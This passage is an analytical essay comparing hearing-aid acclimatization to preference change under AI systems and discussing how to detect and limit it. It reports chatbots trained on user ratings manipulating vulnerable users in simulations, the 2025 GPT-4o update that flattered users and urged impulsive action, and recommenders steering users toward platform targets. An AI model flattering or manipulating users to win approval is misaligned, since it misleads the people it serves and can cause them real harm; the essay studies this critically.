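By 2024, attention had moved from recommenders to chatbots, as developers began to consider training them directly on ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up, in addition to ratings from paid reviewers. In Williams and Carroll's simulations, this kind of training led chatbots to manipulate a vulnerable minority of users.

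Such manipulation might barely change the average rating. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of users are vulnerable and manipulation raises their approval from 60% to 100%. Average approval across all users then rises by only 0.8 percentage points, which would look like an ordinary small improvement. Training still rewards the manipulation in every conversation where it works. This can happen without anyone's preferences changing, as long as some users approve of manipulative replies when they get them.

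About five months after that study, OpenAI had a related problem with real users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

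The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because the update combined several changes, including some to memory, we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings alone contributed.

Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' response and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

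In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Kirk's results support part of this, since early ratings did exaggerate the lasting appeal of friendliness. But long-term satisfaction, like real-time and final reward, can go up because the system has changed the user. Someone who has grown attached to a flattering chatbot may report being very satisfied with it.

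### Changed preferences and misleading feedback

There is little evidence that users' preferences changed during the GPT-4o episode. The update was fully available for only a few days. More likely, the ratings were a poor guide from the start, because people approved of replies they would have judged differently with more information or thought.

Suppose Joan asks a chatbot whether to put her savings into her nephew's restaurant. One reply praises her generosity and tells her to trust her instincts, while the other says she could lose the money. The table shows which reply she might prefer at three points, if she uses a flattering chatbot for the four weeks in between.

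| What has happened | Day 1, first reading | Day 1, after a friend explains the risks | Day 28, with the risks fresh in her mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her first answer was misleading | Flattering | Candid | Candid |
| Her preference has changed | Candid | Candid | Flattering |
| Both | Flattering | Candid | Flattering |

In the first row, Joan wanted sound advice all along but misjudged which reply offered it. A developer should discount her first rating, and would be wrong to say that what she wants had changed. In the second row, her rating on day 1 was sound, but after a month of flattery she has come to like it. The developer has to decide whether to serve her earlier preference or her current one. In the third row, her choice on first reading on day 1 matches her choice on day 28, so the two thumbs-ups would look like evidence of a stable preference.

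OpenAI's early user tests used thumbs-up ratings, which record only a user's reaction on first reading a reply. The ratings therefore couldn't show whether people would still value a reply after checking it or were merely pleased by it at first. More ratings of the same kind would not have helped, because everyone who misjudged a reply would have added to the same error.

The falling ratings in Kirk's trial fit neither description neatly. Participants who called the friendly versions engaging in the first session were probably right about that session. Their ratings mislead only if a developer uses them to predict the twentieth. The later decline doesn't have to mean that their tastes changed, since a joke is less funny the tenth time even to someone whose sense of humour is the same. Giving participants a few weeks off and then a new, equally friendly chatbot would help to separate the effect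 of repetition from a change in taste. If their ratings returned to the original level, they had probably just grown tired of the old chatbot. If the ratings stayed low, the month had probably made friendliness itself less appealing to them.

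## Ways to ask users who are still adapting, and where the comparison breaks down

One way to find out why someone's ratings of a chatbot fell would be to have them take a few weeks off and then start fresh. Hearing researchers and clinicians have other ways to question people who are still getting used to a device. They did not design these methods for AI, so the AI counterparts are analogies unless an AI study has used the same method.

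### Repeating the same question

Asking Joan to choose between 20 and 25 dB several times in each session helps to separate a change of mind from guessing. Suppose she picks 20 dB with probability p in the first session and q in the second. Two answers from the first session agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the same formula with q applies to the second. Two answers from different sessions agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If we subtract this from the average agreement within sessions, what remains is

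(p − q)²

The difference between agreement within a session and agreement across sessions is zero if her preference has not changed, however noisy her answers are. If p is 80% and q is 20%, answers agree 68% of the time within a session and 32% across sessions, a difference that is easy to detect. If p is 65% and q is 35%, the figures are 54.5% and 45.5%, and detecting the difference takes many answers.

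Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer asked about each change ten times, but all within an hour, so their data measure noise in the answers but not drift in preferences. The study of kidney choices repeated pairs within and across sessions, and a chatbot developer could do the same with pairs of replies.

This method can fail because a user who remembers her last answer may repeat it. The questions can also create the preference they are supposed to measure. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preference had been weak or uncertain. Joan, who can barely tell 20 dB from 25 dB, might come to prefer whichever she picked first.

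### Comparing new users with experienced ones

Scores can rise during a trial because people have practised the test. *Effects of Adaptive Non-linear Frequency Compression in Hearing Aids* followed people for 12 weeks as they got used to a feature that moves high-pitched sounds to lower frequencies. They got better at recognizing Mandarin speech and rated the sound more highly, but the improvement did not depend on which setting they used. The researchers suspected it came from practice. A group already used to the feature would have shown how much practice alone contributes.

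Such a group can be hard to find, because people may have experience of some amplified sounds and not others. Arbogast, Moore and colleagues (2019), in *Achieved Gain and Subjective Outcomes for a Wide-Bandwidth Contact Hearing Aid*, tested the Earlens, a device that vibrates the eardrum directly. It amplifies sounds up to 10,000 Hz, while most aids give useful gain only up to 4000 or 5000 Hz. Of the 94 participants, 77 had worn hearing aids before, so they were used to amplification at low pitches but new to it at high ones. After audiologists adjusted the first fitting, the average gain below 6000 Hz was close to the formula's standard prescription, while the gain between 6000 and 10,000 Hz matched what the formula recommends for new wearers.

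An AI company could compare new users with long-time users after an update. But someone who has used a chatbot for years only to write code is still new to confiding in it. Long-time users also chose to stay, and they formed their habits with earlier versions.

### Randomizing the starting setting

Randomly assigning starting settings shows how far a person's final setting depends on the first one. Each person is a new wearer only once, so the trial would have to compare people given different starting settings. If final settings had a standard deviation of 5 dB within each group, the trial would need about 44 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3 dB difference between the group averages. Some people would start with a setting that their audiologist thought wrong, and the results would not show which final setting was better.

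Kirk's four-week trial, which randomly assigned people to friendlier or colder chatbots, is a close AI counterpart. Recommender systems more often randomize during use. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) describes an "explore periodically" policy, in which a platform repeats whatever has earned the highest reward so far but recommends something random at regular intervals. The random items show what a user will click on now. They can't show what she would have liked if the platform had begun differently, because earlier recommendations may already have changed her tastes. The highest reward may also be an old one, in which case the platform keeps recommending what suited her weeks ago.

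### Asking again after a period of use

First impressions of amplified sound may not last, which is one reason to let people try hearing aids before they commit to them. *Hearing aid trial periods* explains that the brain needs time to get used to speech and background noise again. In Germany, according to Hoppe and Hesse, most insurers require people to try at least three devices, and then pay for the one with the best speech test result. But if a first-time wearer tries them one after another, the order may sway her, as it apparently did with the two acoustically identical fittings.

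Clinicians also need to ask wearers what they prefer, not just wait for complaints. Knoetze and colleagues describe a trial by Almufarrij and colleagues in which new wearers started with much less gain than prescribed and later had it raised to the prescription. Only 20% requested adjustments, though the wearers rated the lower gain as more comfortable. Their preferences stayed stable over six weeks, which is some evidence against rapid adaptation. But among the 11 people NAL followed, the average preferred gain rose for two years, so six weeks may have been too soon to ask.

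An AI developer could ask users to rate a reply again a week later, when they know how the advice turned out. This would catch some of the flattering replies that get an immediate thumbs-up. It would miss people who had stopped using the product, perhaps because the advice was bad, and it wouldn't undo any influence the system had already had on users' preferences. The developer would still have to decide how much to discount the first rating.

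### Going back to the old setting

Suppose Joan prefers 25 dB of gain after three months. If she agrees, the audiologist could return her to 20 dB for two weeks without telling her in advance when the change will happen. If she soon asks for more gain, her preference for 25 dB is probably more than a habit of accepting whatever setting she has. If she is content, either setting may suit her, or she may get used to any setting within two weeks.

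A blind comparison can help decide between these. *Effectiveness of a Self-Fitting Tool for User-Driven Fitting of Hearing Aids* used two hearing aids on each ear, one with the audiologist's settings and the other with the wearer's own. Wearers switched between "red" and "green", and neither they nor the experimenter knew which was which. Wearers did not have to remember a sound from weeks earlier. However, a short comparison can't show how either setting would seem after a month.

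Returning a hearing aid to its earlier setting doesn't undo the wearer's adaptation. In Gatehouse's study, the fitted ear became worse at recognizing ordinary unaided speech, so Joan might do worse when she returns to 20 dB than she did in her first week. The problem is greater with AI. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o within days, but it couldn't remove what users remembered or had already done on the model's advice. A user who badly wants an old companion chatbot back may have benefited from it, or she may just be attached to it.

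### Checking choices against an outside measure

Speech tests and other outside measures don't rely on the wearer's opinion. Hoppe and Hesse argue that these measures are essential because wearers cannot judge the benefit well. They recommend measuring the device's output and testing the wearer's hearing with and without it, as well as asking about daily life. For speech in noise, the target in German guidelines is an improvement of more than 2 dB, meaning that the wearer should understand half the speech at a signal-to-noise ratio more than 2 dB lower with the aids than without them.

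This kind of test can reveal that people have got used to a poor setting. *Experienced Adult Cochlear Implant Users Show Improved Speech Recognition* studied 18 people with cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve electrically. When researchers changed the settings these people were used to so that they met standard targets, 16 of them recognized speech better, and the average score rose from 83.1% to 88.0%. Implants aren't hearing aids, but the result shows that a setting someone has used for a long time isn't necessarily the best one for them.

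Confirming that a hearing aid meets its target doesn't show that it helps the wearer. *Outcomes of real-ear measurement-based fitting in unilateral hearing aid users* calls measurement in the ear canal the gold standard for confirming that an aid delivers the prescribed gain, but Joan's aid could match the formula and still suit her badly. It is also uncertain whether individual prescriptions lead to better outcomes, so Almufarrij, Dillon and Munro (2021) planned a systematic review of the question in *Is the outcome of fitting hearing aids to adults affected*. In a trial of 37 people that Itatani and Zavaglia describe, ready-made presets did about as well as NAL-NL2 on most measures. A speech test can rule out bad settings but often can't show which acceptable setting is best.

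Some AI systems have good outside measures. Programs can be tested, and a student who loves her flattering AI tutor may still fail the exam. There is no such measure for taste in films. Any single measure can also mislead if a system optimizes for it alone. For example, a hearing aid tuned only for speech scores might be so loud that Joan stops wearing it.

### Raising the gain gradually

Unlike the methods above, which are ways to find out what Joan wants, gradual adjustment is meant to change what she wants. The audiologist can raise the gain over several visits or let the manufacturer's "automatic acclimatization" feature do it.

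Automatic increases in gain could help Joan because she may give up if she starts at full gain, but may never hear what the aid could give her if she stays at the comfortable level. They also save her from repeated appointments.

In the second of two trials of the Earlens device, audiologists switched on the gradual-increase feature for 14 people. It first reduced the gain, only between 6000 and 10,000 Hz for nine of them and at all frequencies for the other five, then raised it over one to six weeks. By 90 days, average high-frequency output had risen by 4 to 10 dB but was still 5 to 10 dB below the prescription, because audiologists had turned it down for comfort, sound quality or whistling feedback. Arbogast and colleagues did not randomly choose who got the feature, so the trial can't show that gradual increases made people accept more sound. Some of the researchers worked for Earlens.

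Clinicians may also start new wearers with too little gain. Hearing Review found that manufacturers' default gain had fallen since 1998, especially around 1000 Hz, and noted that new wearers may now need a smaller reduction than clinicians expect from past experience. An audiologist who still subtracts the old amount from the new default in effect reduces the gain twice.

#### "You will get used to it"

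The audiologist can use this reassurance to excuse a bad fitting. If Joan complains in her second week, he can say it is too early to judge, and if she complains again in her third month, he can say that some people take a year. Unless they agree on a date by which the sound should have improved, no complaint can count as evidence against the fitting.

Some complaints are about faults in the device that need fixing. In the Earlens trials, wearers said that the sound was harsh or that "s" sounds stood out too much. Arbogast and colleagues attribute this at least partly to how the device limited its loudest output at the time, which the company later improved. If these wearers had been told to wait, some might have adapted to the fault, as the implant users apparently did to their old settings, and their satisfaction would have hidden the problem.

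Automatic increases make such problems easier to miss. Hoppe and Hesse warn that a wearer may reject the aid without the professional noticing. The steps can also be too small for wearers to object to, such as the 1 dB a week that Mueller suggests.

However, the audiologist can ask for Joan's consent before she starts, after telling her what the target is, that it comes from an average, and when they will review it. The aid can keep the starting setting as a second program so that she can compare the two. She can halt the increases, or return the aid if she dislikes the result.

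These safeguards work only if the clinic and manufacturer honor them. Mueller hopes the wearer won't notice the increases, but she can consent to them only by agreeing beforehand. A volume control is no substitute for a stop button if the programmed gain keeps rising whatever volume she sets. If she has 30 days to return the aid and the increases last six weeks, she has to decide whether to keep it before she has heard the final setting. Once she has adapted, the old program may sound dull whether the new one is good or only familiar, so she needs a speech test as well as a comparison.

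With those safeguards and a measured fitting, gradual increases seem justified for people with more than a mild hearing loss, the group in which NAL found adaptation. For people with mild loss, there is little evidence of a change worth waiting for. Knoetze and colleagues suggest tying increases to the wearer's feedback, such as ratings of comfort. This would be safer than a fixed schedule, as long as the device doesn't treat a lack of feedback as approval.

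### Gradual steps towards a platform's target

Proactive recommender systems lead users towards a chosen item through a series of recommendations they are likely to accept. *ProRL* (Hou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of steering a science fiction fan towards comedy. The system first recommends *WALL-E*, then *Zootopia*, which mixes animation with comedy, and finally *The Secret Life of Walter Mitty*.

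Their system earns a reward for making the user more interested in the target and for choosing steps she will probably accept. Part of the reward for interest is the increase in the logarithm of the probability that she would accept the target. If that probability rises from 1% to 3%, this part is about 1.1. The probabilities come from a simulated user, a model trained on people's past choices. The reward doesn't depend on whether she would agree to the goal or be better off for reaching it.

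Under ordinary training, the system soon produced nearly identical paths of the maximum length. Each extra recommendation raised the reward on average, so the system learned to lengthen the paths before it learned to steer people well. Hou and colleagues solved this by subtracting the average reward per step, so that adding a step no longer raised the average reward by itself.

Joan's audiologist and this recommender use much the same technique. The audiologist's target is based on research into what helps people hear, and the audiologist can explain it to Joan. The recommender's target is whatever the platform specifies. Hou and colleagues give the example of a streaming service that has just acquired an exclusive jazz catalogue. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) observes that most earlier work on such systems leaves unclear how the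 targets are chosen. Its own targets are meant to be fair to the recommended items, which is not the same as serving the user.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The comparison with hearing aids is closest when an AI system has an independent test of success. A coding assistant may have a better test than a hearing aid does, because software tests can be more exact than speech tests. For companionship and political opinion, people disagree about what success would be.

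Changes to hearing aid settings are also easier to reverse than a chatbot's effects on its users. Joan's audiologist can restore the old gain in seconds, and the experienced wearers in Mueller's trial showed no sign of lasting adaptation to a high or low starting gain. But conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months, and restoring an earlier model won't recover savings that Joan put into her nephew's restaurant on a chatbot's advice.

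A hearing aid affects few preferences. Kanwal and Tran distinguish between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. More gain may change which sounds Joan finds comfortable, but she will probably still want to follow conversation in cafés, and she can use that goal to judge the change. A chatbot that she consults about everything could change both what she wants and the goals she would use to judge that change. Monitoring so many preferences is also hard. If a developer ran independent tests for drift on 20 preferences that had not changed, each with a 5% false alarm rate, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

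Providers' interests differ too, though hearing care has its own conflicts of interest. *Characteristics of Older Adults Seeking Hearing Aids for the First Time* suggests that dispensers in mainland China set the gain low to encourage people to accept the aids, which presumably leads to sales. A manufacturer may also benefit if Joan gets used to its brand's sound, but it earns nothing extra if she comes to like 25 dB instead of 20 dB. A platform paid for attention, however, can profit every day from a change in its users' tastes. Those users may be glad of the change, but the platform's assurance that they will be is weaker evidence than one from someone with nothing to gain.

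### What should guide a system when preferences move

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and propose five constraints on it, which they call meta-preferences. A system should not set a person's wants, goals and values against each other, and she should be able to endorse the outcome in hindsight. It should change her preferences only within limits and not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. The constraint on beliefs applies directly to telling a hearing aid wearer "you will get used to it", because this is a factual claim that the evidence supports for only some wearers.

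The limit on influence compares a person's preferences with what they would have been under a baseline policy. It caps both the distance between the two at each moment and the sum of these distances over time. The cap on the sum penalizes a change for lasting, even after the preference has stopped moving. Suppose Joan's preferred gain rises by 1 dB a month for five months and then stays there, while under the baseline it would not have changed. The distances add up to 15 after five months, and each further month adds 5. A cap of 30 would be reached after eight months, three months after her preference stopped changing.

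Kanwal and Tran intend the cap at each moment to control the speed of change, but as written it controls only the distance. A 5 dB cap, for example, would allow a 5 dB jump in one month. Capping the monthly increase in distance would control the speed. They offer the mathematics as a sketch and leave the limits and the baseline open. For an AI tutor, they suggest the baseline might be a human tutor. They accept that a baseline of no intervention fails when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. They think requirements should grow with a system's influence, which implies lighter controls for a hearing aid than for a companion chatbot.

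Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject preferences as the basic target of alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that preferences can adapt to bad circumstances. If Joan changes her mind because she has learned what more gain can do for her, a system can serve her later, better-informed preference. But if her taste has only drifted, the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one, and the system needs another standard.

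Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take that standard from the system's role. A good assistant admits that it may not know what someone wants. It helps her with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, lets her values develop without manipulating them, and respects other people. They accept that learning preferences can be enough for a system with a narrow task. On this view, an aid could learn Joan's favourite café setting, but professional standards would govern whether to lead her towards a higher one.

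Role standards require the audiologist to explain, measure and offer a choice, but they don't specify whether to set 20 or 25 dB. The standards can also be mistaken. For example, large gain reductions for every new wearer became common in fitting software despite weak evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that everyone affected should negotiate the standards, which lets people correct such mistakes but doesn't guarantee that they will.

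The two proposals would differ on a gifted maths tutor who turns a bored pupil into an enthusiast. Kanwal and Tran's limit could forbid this because it changes his preferences a great deal, unless the baseline was another tutor who would have done much the same. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would care more about whether she taught him well or manipulated him.

In *How Purposeful Adaptive Responses to Adverse Conditions Facilitate Successful Auditory Functioning*, Beechey and Naylor (2025) propose a conceptual model in which a listener has a fairly stable purpose, such as following a conversation, and compares what she hears with what that purpose requires. If she hears too little, she leans closer, concentrates harder or asks the speaker to repeat something. Once she hears well enough, she stops. With a well-fitted aid, she has to do less of this.

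This could also explain a change in preferred gain. If Joan starts sitting nearer to her friends, she may need less gain although her purpose is the same. A device that recorded only her settings would wrongly infer that her preferences had changed. Canadian Audiologist's *Purposeful Adaptive Responses for Successful Auditory Functioning*, a short review of the model, suggests that hearing aids might use real-time information about such behaviour to personalize their adjustments.

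A stable purpose would also help in judging AI systems, but the systems may be able to change a user's purpose. Someone might start using a chatbot to practise talking to people and end up preferring to talk to the chatbot. The purposes of people with hearing loss can change too. Beechey and Naylor note that people may give up on understanding someone because they fear that asking again will make them look old. If Joan stops going to cafés because conversation there is too tiring, she will make fewer adjustments and fewer complaints, and her aid's records will look like those of a satisfied wearer. Asking which gain she prefers wouldn't uncover the problem, so it might help to ask where she no longer goes.
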